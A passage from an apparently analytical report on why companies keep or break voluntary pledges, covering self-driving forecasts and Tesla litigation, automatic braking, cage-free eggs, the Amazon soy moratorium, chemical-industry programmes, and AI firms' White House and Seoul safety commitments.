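Forecasters with no cars to sell made similar mistakes. In 2016 Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, not all of them fully autonomous, according to Gizmodo Australia. Ford and GM also invested heavily on the strength of their own forecasts, so they are unlikely to have thought the technology was hopeless. In 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." But better forecasts were available. Gizmodo Australia noted that the consultancy McKinsey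 had warned in 2017 that validating level 4 cars might take years because they had to be exposed to so many uncommon situations.

Deliberate overstatement means giving a date that one doesn't believe, or has no basis for believing. A missed date fits either explanation. To tell them apart, an investigator would need evidence from the time of the forecast:

- internal schedules, and any warnings from engineers about the date
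- what the company told regulators, who can punish a false answer, compared with what it told customers
- whether it ordered vehicles and prepared a service as if it believed the date
- whether it changed its method of forecasting after earlier misses

On the public evidence, honest optimism better explains Ford's and GM's forecasts. Tesla is harder to judge. Its first forecast of a coast-to-coast drive fits the planning fallacy reasonably well, but by April 2019 Musk had missed several dates and was still "very confident" of the next one. He may have been overstating his confidence, or he may have been sincerely optimistic and not learned from his misses. At the same event he said of some estimates of robotaxi owners' earnings, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there." That was careless, but it isn't evidence about how he chose the date.

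### What American law did about the claims

American law makes it difficult for investors to sue over a forecast that proves wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 has a *safe harbor* for forward-looking statements such as forecasts, plans and goals, which protects a company if it accompanies them with meaningful warnings. BP included its long cautionary statement for this reason. Without such protection, companies might tell investors very little about their plans, for fear of being sued each time one failed.

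The protection is broad. In January 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's 2017 statements that it would be able to make 5,000 cars a week. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the court held that internal disagreement was not enough by itself to show intent to deceive, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*.

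Investors also lost a lawsuit over Musk's statements about self-driving from 2019 to 2023. A trial judge dismissed the case in September 2024, finding most of the statements protected as forward-looking, too general to sue over, or not false when made (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024)). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), and Mealey's reported in January 2026 that the court had refused to rehear the case (*9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026)).

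The appeal judges considered eight statements about timing and treated at least four as clearly opinions. Investors can challenge an opinion by showing that the speaker did not honestly hold it or, in some cases, that it was misleading about the facts behind it. These investors had not alleged enough to do either. They pointed to letters from late 2020 and March 2021 between Tesla and California regulators, but the judges said later letters could not show that earlier statements had been false. The judges also said that Tesla had never told the regulators the timeline was impossible, and that its statements to them concerned only the feature for driving on city streets. Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the technology might take longer than planned.

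The judges found that the investors' complaint lacked enough specific facts to proceed, not that Musk was sincere. The case therefore ended before the investors could use it to obtain Tesla's internal schedules, which are among the best evidence for telling optimism from deceit.

Tesla's customers sued over a claim about existing cars, not a forecast. In October 2016 the company announced that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving (Automotive Fleet's *Tesla Production Adds Self-Driving Hardware* (2016)). In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of Californian buyers to sue as a group, citing the question of whether the cars lacked the necessary sensors and Tesla's inability to "demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles". On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed her decision because the buyers could not show that every one of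 them had seen the hardware claim (Vadum's *Tesla Wins Round In FSD False-Ad Suit As Court Tosses Class Certification* (2026)).

That ruling reduces the expected penalty, since few people will pay a lawyer to sue individually for several thousand dollars. It leaves open whether the claim was false, and the case has gone back to the lower court.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had more success. In November 2023 it formally accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive autonomously then and still cannot, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). According to Electrek (2026), an administrative judge wrote that the naming followed a tradition of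 "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days.

The DMV accepted the findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not impose the suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

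In the same month, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the DMV's order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear statements that they don't make the car autonomous (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

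So far, American authorities have acted against Tesla over how it describes its current cars, but not over its missed dates. The largest sum came from a case about a fatal crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026), a Miami jury in 2025 found Tesla partly responsible for a death involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $240 million.

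In October 2026 a court in Seoul also rejected refund claims from 88 Tesla owners. It found that the package had never come with a promise of driving without human involvement, and that further features depended on technical progress and official approval (Realtid's *Domstol*).

### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead of its American rivals. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had been in ten that February. State data show that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was its busiest month in the state, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so the number of rides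 alone doesn't show whether the business is profitable.

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in the summer of 2025. Some of its cars still had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat in January 2026, though by late October Realtid reported that Musk's driverless taxi had begun running on Texas roads. Amazon backs Zoox, another American competitor. Driverless taxis have been available in the Chinese city of Wuhan since at least early 2024.

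Waymo's daily rides in California are about 5% of the million trips it imagined in 2018. Even so, the technology that Brin described in 2012 exists, and many people use it every day. Some pessimists were wrong too. In 2019 Autocar suggested that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for anyone outside Phoenix, but California approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Zimmer, who had once expected driverless cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years, said in 2022 that they would not replace drivers for at least a decade.

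### Failing to build and declining to act

One could object that these cases don't belong in a study of broken pledges, because a forecast is not a pledge. If a weather forecaster predicts sun and it rains, she has made a mistake but hasn't broken her word. On this view, Ford's forecast for 2021 was wrong, but it would be unfair to group the company with BP, which could have produced less oil and chose not to.

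The objection is mostly right. A useful test is whether the company could have done what it said on the due date if it had been willing to pay. BP could have, but Ford could not have put a high-volume fleet of safe driverless cars on the road in 2021 however much it spent, so the keeping condition doesn't explain Ford's miss. Including the eight forecasts in a failure rate for pledges would make companies look less trustworthy than they are. The eight are also not a fair sample of forecasts, because people remember the boldest claims.

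However, companies presented some forecasts in ways that invited people to rely on them. Ford announced an "intention to deliver", and Tesla took money for software that it would supply later. Even if the invention fails, a seller that takes payment in advance can describe the current product accurately, tell buyers when the date changes and offer refunds. Promises to do these things would be conduct pledges, and a company that broke them could not blame the difficulty of the technology.

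A company that fails to build something on time can also later decide to stop trying. Ford missed its date because the car wasn't ready, but in 2022 it chose to stop funding the work. That choice did depend on costs and benefits, including the chance that billions more would still not produce a profitable car. Waymo kept going and launched its service late.

These cases are therefore weak evidence about conduct pledges, because they don't show how often a company declines to do something it can do, such as publishing test results before a release. Several of the same carmakers kept a pledge to fit automatic emergency braking, which already existed. The forecasts are better evidence about how companies behave when announcing an early date attracts money and missing it rarely brings legal penalties.

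They are also relevant to pledges that involve both a company's conduct and an invention. A company that promises not to release a product until it has a reliable safety test can keep that promise by holding the product back, even if nobody invents the test. But a promise to have the test ready by a certain year is a forecast much like Ford's.

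## Voluntary pledges that were kept, and what set them apart

In March 2016, a few months before Ford forecast its driverless fleet, Ford and 19 other carmakers promised to fit nearly all new cars in the United States with automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't braked. By the end of 2023, all 20 had kept the promise for ordinary cars. Food companies have also kept most of the cage-free egg pledges due by 2024, and for well over a decade soy traders largely kept a promise not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon.

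### Automatic emergency braking

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, negotiated the braking pledge jointly with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Ten carmakers joined in September 2015 and ten more in March 2016, according to NHTSA. Together they had more than 99% of the American market, so none risked losing many customers to a cheaper rival that had not joined.

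IIHS (2016) published precise terms for the pledge. The system would be standard on "virtually all" vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds by 1 September 2022, and on trucks of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds by 1 September 2025. It had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both tests. Each carmaker signed a letter and submitted yearly figures, which went into a public file. The magazine publisher Consumer Reports helped with the monitoring, and NHTSA kept working on a regulation in the meantime.

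The yearly figures made it obvious who was behind. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that ten companies had already passed 95%, the share that counted as "virtually all", while five had fitted the system to less than half their vehicles. Five were still short a year before the deadline:

| Carmaker | Share of light vehicles with the system, year to August 2022 | Year to August 2023 |
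|---|---|---|
| Kia | 94% | 100% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 75% | 99% |
| General Motors | 73% | 98% |
| Maserati | 71% | 96% |
| Porsche | 70% | 96% |

These figures come from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). They leave out some cars with manual gearboxes, for which the carmakers had an extra two years. The carmakers also vouched for the performance of their own systems and didn't have to send updates after meeting the target.

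Heavier trucks lagged. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had the system on all of theirs, Ford on 78%, Stellantis on 47% and General Motors on 6%. Yet IIHS counted General Motors as already meeting the 2025 goal, because by then the test was whether 95% of a company's *whole* output had the system. The 2016 pledge had been to put it on virtually all of the heavier trucks. Suppose a company makes 970,000 light vehicles, 98% of them equipped, and 30,000 heavier ones, 6% of them equipped. Its overall figure is 95.2%, so it passes the later test even though 94% of its heavier trucks lack the system.

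It is unclear how much of this the pledge caused. NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make the system standard three years sooner than a regulation could, but that estimate uses regulation rather than no action as the baseline, and the technology was already spreading. Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla reached 95% by 2019, three years early, and may well have done so without the pledge. The jumps of 24 to 26 percentage points at four companies in the final year are better evidence that the deadline mattered, although redesigned models could have contributed.

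The carmakers' promise was also fairly modest. They kept it by installing a system that several of them already sold, but they are resisting a requirement to install one that works much better. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and to detect pedestrians in the dark, by September 2029 (National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA put the cost at $354 million a year, or roughly $22 for each of the approximately 16 million vehicles sold. The industry's trade association sued, calling the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology (Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). In November 2026 the regulator proposed a two-year delay because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Land Line's *NHTSA*).

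### Cage-free eggs

Most of the world's laying hens live in small wire cages. Since about 2015, animal welfare groups have pressed restaurants, supermarkets and food manufacturers to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by 2025. In 2016 The Humane League, an American charity, founded a coalition of such groups called the Open Wing Alliance, which produces the main count of the results.

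By the coalition's count, companies kept 1,199 of the 1,342 cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2023, or 89% (The Baja Post, *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled*, 2024). The rate rose to 92% for pledges due by the end of 2024 (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, 2025).

The two percentages describe different groups, so the increase doesn't show that companies improved. Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* puts the later count at 1,147 companies, and 92% of that is about 1,055. The later count covers an extra year of deadlines but includes fewer pledges, and fewer successes, than the first. The coalition may have removed companies that closed or merged, or started counting companies instead of separate pledges.

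The people who count fulfilled pledges also ran the campaigns. This gives them a reason to announce high rates, which make the campaigns look effective, but also a reason to expose companies that fall short. They rely heavily on what companies publish. They also count each company once, whatever its size, so a small café chain that keeps its pledge can offset a supermarket group that doesn't. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports that 45.7% of American laying hens were in cage-free housing in August 2025, so most were still in cages.

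Some companies that made cage-free pledges had to change anyway. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a guide to the evidence on such campaigns, treats legal bans on cages as a complication in measuring the pledges' effect. California bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, so a national chain had to find cage-free suppliers for its Californian shops whether or not it had made a pledge.

The 92% excludes the largest batch of pledges, the more than 1,000 that fell due in 2025, according to the Open Wing Alliance (2026). That is almost as many as in the whole earlier count, so if companies kept only half of them, the overall rate would drop to about 72%. The Alliance has not published a full count for 2025, but the individual cases are worse than the earlier rate would suggest. The American supermarket chain Kroger missed its deadline (Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal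 welfare*). Among American food manufacturers, Hershey, Danone and Campbell's have switched completely, while Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood removed their pledges, which counts as dropping them (The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026)).

Companies that had promised to go cage-free worldwide did much better in the West than in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, compares their own figures:

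| Company | Western markets | Asian markets |
|---|---|---|
| IHG (hotels) | 99.2% of American hotels in line with the pledge | 0% in Greater China |
| Marriott (hotels) | 90.8% of spending on eggs at managed American hotels | 59.1% at managed hotels in Greater China |
| Unilever (food) | 100% of eggs in Europe and North America | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) |

Unilever has said it will end its global cage-free egg pledge, although the Open Wing Alliance had praised its efforts in August 2025. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and will "monitor the availability and affordability" of them elsewhere. The caterer Sodexo has moved its deadline to as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing. Most businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 haven't delivered, according to *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments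 In China* (Mukha, 2026).

Companies that break these pledges can expect somebody to notice. On 13 January 2026, less than two weeks after the deadline, the Open Wing Alliance publicly named nine restaurant and café companies that had not reported meeting it, including Krispy Kreme and Shake Shack, and called them "Rotten Eggs". In Jiang and colleagues' study, by contrast, only 3 of the 88 companies that admitted missing a climate target got any news coverage for it.

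### The Amazon soy moratorium

In 2006 Greenpeace reported that it had traced soy from recently cleared Amazon forest to chickens sold by European fast-food restaurants. McDonald's and other buyers pressured their suppliers. That July, the two associations whose members handled about 90% of Brazil's soy trade promised not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared from then on. The promise was to last two years, but the traders kept renewing it and eventually made it indefinite. They also moved the cut-off date to July 2008, which excused land cleared in the first two years.

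A working group of traders, environmental groups and, later, the Brazilian government ran the monitoring. Satellite images showed where farmers had cleared forest and whether they were growing soy there. If they were, the traders had to refuse crops from those farms. Farmers could not hide a blocked field from the satellites, though they could sometimes pass off its soy as the harvest of another field.

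Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2015 that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the 2006 moratorium. By 2014 the figure was about 1%. The Brazilian government had also tightened its policing of deforestation over the same period, so the traders were not responsible for the whole decline. To separate the moratorium's effect from the government's, Robert Heilmayr and colleagues compared land suitable for soy with other land, inside and outside the Amazon, before and after 2006. They estimated in *Nature Food* in 2020 that the moratorium had prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, plus or minus 9,000. It did not protect the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, where soy farmers continued to clear land.

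The moratorium cost the traders little because farmers could expand onto plentiful old cattle pasture. Landowners who had a legal right to clear some of their forest bore most of the cost, because nobody would buy what they grew there. They complained for years that private companies were overriding Brazilian law.

In 2024 the state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, passed a law to withdraw tax benefits from companies that joined agreements stricter than the legal requirements. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium while it investigated whether they were acting as a buyers' cartel, although legal challenges delayed the order. The tax law took effect in January 2026, and the main traders' association announced that month that it was leaving the moratorium. Satellites could still detect a breach as well as before, but C now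 included the lost tax benefits. As with the banks' climate alliance, competition law was a particular threat because the companies had made the promise jointly.

### A target met for disputed reasons

The 33/50 programme is a well-studied example of how hard it is to show that a pledge caused a result. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited several thousand companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 joined. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or falling short, but they already had to publish their releases of these chemicals every year. Releases reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early.

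The baseline was three years older than the programme, so cuts that companies made before they were invited to join counted towards the target. If releases had been falling by 10% a year anyway, because of other rules and better equipment, they would have been down 34% after four years (1 – 0.9⁴) and 52% after seven (1 – 0.9⁷). The EPA would then have met both targets even if the programme had had no effect.

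Economists who compared participants with other companies have disagreed about what the programme achieved. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) found that joining led chemical companies to make significant cuts. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out by law anyway, and found no reduction in several industries, including chemicals. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) concluded that participants had mostly continued a decline that began before the programme. Madhu Khanna and Xiang Bi re-examined the programme in 2012 and found an effect. The answer evidently depends on which chemicals researchers include and how they account for companies having chosen to join. The same doubt applies to the carmakers and the food companies, which nobody has studied as closely.

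### Responsible Care without sanctions

Unlike the EPA's programme, the chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, had no numerical target, so King and Lenox had to work out a standard themselves. They used the typical pollution for a plant of a given size and line of business. By that standard, members improved no faster than other chemical firms.

To explain this, King and Lenox argue that informal pressure works only if a firm that does nothing faces something worse than embarrassment. The programme's defenders had expected embarrassment to be enough. Executives would have to describe their progress in front of their peers, which would embarrass the laggards, and good practice would spread from the leading firms to the rest. But without a harsher consequence, a poor performer can join, share in the reputation of the better firms and carry on as before. In terms of the keeping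 condition, L was close to zero for a member that fell short, and p was also low because members graded themselves.

Later work partly supports this. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that Responsible Care tended to attract the more polluting firms in its industry, whereas a programme with explicit penalties attracted cleaner ones. Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) followed the chemical industry up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar non-member plants. But in a companion study they found that members had considerably fewer industrial accidents. Accidents harm the firm and are hard to hide, so firms have reason to follow safety practices even without enforcement.

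In 2005 the association began to require independent certification of its members' management systems. This fixes part of the problem, because an outsider now checks whether the practices are in place. But the auditor doesn't certify a level of emissions, so a firm with good paperwork can pass despite high releases. All of the emissions studies cited above end before the change, so they can't show whether it helped.

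### Reviews of many schemes

Single cases can mislead, so reviews of many schemes are a useful check. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, 2008) pooled earlier academic studies that together covered more than 30,000 firms, and judged success by whether participants' environmental performance improved more than that of non-participants. Non-participants improved by nearly 8% more, and the gap was wider in programmes whose members monitored themselves. Darnall and Sides published this academic study in a policy journal and had no obvious stake in the answer, but their review inherits the weaknesses of the studies it pooled, including the difficulty of finding a fair comparison group.

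The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, published *Using Regulation as a Last Resort?* in 2015. It assessed 161 voluntary schemes on whether their targets were ambitious, whether participants met them, and whether enough companies took part. More than 80% of the schemes did poorly on at least one of these criteria.

The RSPB sponsored the review and campaigns for environmental regulation, so it had an interest in finding that voluntary schemes fail. The review's test is also strict. If each scheme had a 60% chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others, it would have only a 22% chance (0.6³) of passing all three. About 78% of schemes would then fail at least one criterion, even though most would pass any given one. The finding that over 80% did poorly on something is therefore compatible with a fair number of schemes meeting their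 targets. Still, the criteria are sensible. A scheme that sets an easy target, or that most of the industry ignores, achieves little even if it succeeds. The braking pledge would arguably have lost marks for ambition.

### Conditions that recur

Six conditions come up repeatedly in the pledges that companies kept. Each of them affects a term in the keeping condition, C ≤ B + p × L:

| Condition | Term it affects | Example |
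|---|---|---|
| Precise promise | Raises p, because outsiders can recognise a breach | 95% of light vehicles, with a minimum cut in speed |
| Control over the result | Makes the pledge feasible, and keeps C from depending on others | Carmakers decide what to fit; hotels in China need farms that don't yet exist |
| Low cost | Lowers C | Soy could expand onto old pasture |
| Few parties | Raises each company's share of B, and makes free riding easier to spot | 20 carmakers with 99% of the market |
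| Outside check | Raises p | Satellite images; yearly tables of carmakers |
| Credible threat | Raises L, or adds avoided regulation to B | A braking regulation in preparation; buyers ready to drop a soy trader |

The braking pledge had all six, and so did the soy moratorium until its cost rose. But companies can also keep a pledge that lacks some of them. The cage-free pledges involved hundreds of food companies rather than a few, but each could keep its own promise without waiting for the rest, so there was little free riding. The 33/50 programme had a precise target and public data but no penalty.

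An outside check is not enough by itself. The companies in the Global Commitment on plastics accepted common definitions and reported every year, but a year before the deadline they were still far short of their 2025 targets as a group. Control and cost seem to matter more. The cage-free pledges give the best evidence because they allow a comparison within a single company. IHG made the same promise everywhere, with the same deadline and the same campaigners watching, yet nearly all its American hotels complied and none in Greater China did. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese customers may care less about caged hens, which would make L smaller there too. But it rules out the explanation that IHG kept the pledge in America simply because it is a company that keeps its promises.

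### How much a few cases can show

The braking, cage-free and soy pledges are in this section because they succeeded, at least for a time, so they are a poor basis for a general rule. If half of all pledges have a feature that doesn't affect the outcome, there is a one in eight chance that all three successes share it. Anyone who checks 20 such features, if they are unrelated to one another, should expect to find two or three that the successes share by chance. The evidence for the six conditions is stronger because there is a reason to expect each of them to work and some of the failures lacked them, though those failures weren't chosen at random either.

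Companies may also accept precise wording and outside checks partly because they already expect to succeed. A company that knows it can meet a target cheaply has little to lose by stating it precisely and letting an outsider check it. Carmakers that already sold cars with the braking system could agree to yearly public tables without much worry. If so, imposing precise wording and outside checks on a reluctant company would help less than the successful cases suggest.

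A better test would be to take every pledge made in a given year, record its wording, cost and monitoring before anyone knew the outcome, and count the results later. Researchers would also have to decide when to count, since the soy moratorium would have been judged a success in any year up to 2025.

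## What AI companies promised on safety and what they did

Two sets of AI safety pledges come close to such a test, because many companies signed the same text and outsiders later checked every signatory. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House. In May 2024, nine of those companies and seven others promised at a summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Nearly all of these are conduct pledges. Testing a model or publishing a document doesn't depend on waste collectors, as Coca-Cola's pledge on recycled bottles did, or on an invention, as Ford's pledge on driverless cars did.

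### Eight promises to the White House

The first seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. To find out what the companies had done, Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise to research risks to society, for instance, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point for each yes supported by documents it had published by 31 December 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, news stories and outside analysis.

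| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models, meaning attack them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges, such as climate change | 35% |
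| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 17% or 23% |

Companies earned 53% of the points on average, or 52% according to the published abstract. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The paper gives two different average scores for protecting them. The abstract gives 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, while the detailed results give 23%, with 10 at zero. The data-analysis firm Palantir accounts for the difference, because it gets full marks in the detailed results but is counted among the zeros in the abstract.

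A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the promise on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. A company that explained in detail how it guards its model weights would help thieves. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights, since a rival with a copy would save the cost of training. Most of the companies with a zero for weights therefore probably protect them better than their scores reflect.

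Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got a perfect score for marking AI-generated content, but eight of the sixteen had nothing to mark because they made no audio or image models. The eight that made such models averaged about 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

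Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, and they agreed 76% of the time. They would have agreed about 50% of the time if they had awarded points at random at the same overall rate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. A company's score on a single question is therefore less reliable than its total.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped by publishing guidance on keeping such promises. But its members are the large developers the White House mainly had in mind, and they have more staff to write safety documents.

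The promises also covered only some models. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any model on the market at the time, including GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. A company that signed in July and never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 could argue that it had no model it had promised to test. Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model whether or not the promises covered it.

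A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward schemes, but these excluded *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The promise was worded so loosely that these schemes arguably complied.

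Stein-Perlman also noted that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, an ability the White House text explicitly mentions. Meta confirmed that it hadn't tested for this specifically, but said it had assessed whether its models could carry out cyberattacks by themselves, which could be considered an earlier step towards the same ability. That is a reasonable argument that the risk was low.

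### A safety framework by February 2025

The Seoul pledge is easier to judge because the companies promised to publish a document by a set date. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below them and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

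| Outcome by December 2025 | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft in February 2025 and the final version in August | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Four more companies joined after the Seoul summit. Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks, but the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax did not. NVIDIA's came late, as an early 2025 copy of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American nonprofit METR, still listed the company without one. By December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, according to *Frontier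 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Ten of the original 16 companies, or 63%, eventually published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test shortly after the deadline and found that only six of the 16, or 38%, had fulfilled every part of the pledge. Meta had published on time but was among the ten that fell short. The group gave no company a grade above B–, and gave six an F.

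Some of the frameworks lack parts that the companies had promised. METR found that three of the 12, those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they say may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they say the commitments are often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them.

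The pledge cannot have caused all of these frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the companies met in Seoul. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline or as it arrived. As with the carmakers that fitted automatic braking in the final year, this timing suggests that the deadline mattered.

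Surprisingly, six of 16 companies failed to produce a document whose contents they could largely choose. Some may have thought the pledge no longer applied to them, because it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for example, had lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But a company that did not expect to have such models could have said so or declined to sign.

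A more general explanation is that the penalty for missing the Seoul deadline was weak. The Midas Project published its grades nine days after the deadline, so a company that missed it could expect outsiders to notice. In the keeping condition, p, the chance of being noticed, was close to 1. But L, the loss from being noticed, was small, because neither host government had attached a penalty and few customers choose an AI model by its maker's safety framework. The companies that missed the deadline did so in public and carried on much as before, whereas companies with climate targets could often miss them without anyone noticing.

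The French developer Mistral AI still had no framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, ranked Mistral last of nine companies and gave it an F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone.

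This reply may be a fair objection to parts of the index, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. The Seoul text has no exception for open models, and Meta published a framework while releasing its own weights. Open release arguably makes a framework more useful, since a company can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

xAI, the American company founded by Elon Musk, also missed a second deadline, which it had set itself. In its draft framework of February 2025, it promised a revised version within three months, but the final framework is dated 20 August, about three months late. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay. The draft also covered only future models, not those already in development.

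### Safety reports that came late

AI companies usually describe a new model's abilities and the results of its safety tests in a document called a *model card* or *system card*. Signatories in both Washington and Seoul promised to report publicly on their models. Three releases in 2025 tested that promise:

| Model | Public release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April, 22 days later | The release was "experimental" |
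| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August, 42 days later | None found |

Google told TechCrunch that it would publish a model card when Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available. It published a short one earlier, but outside researchers complained that it contained too little about the safety tests. In August 2025, about 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

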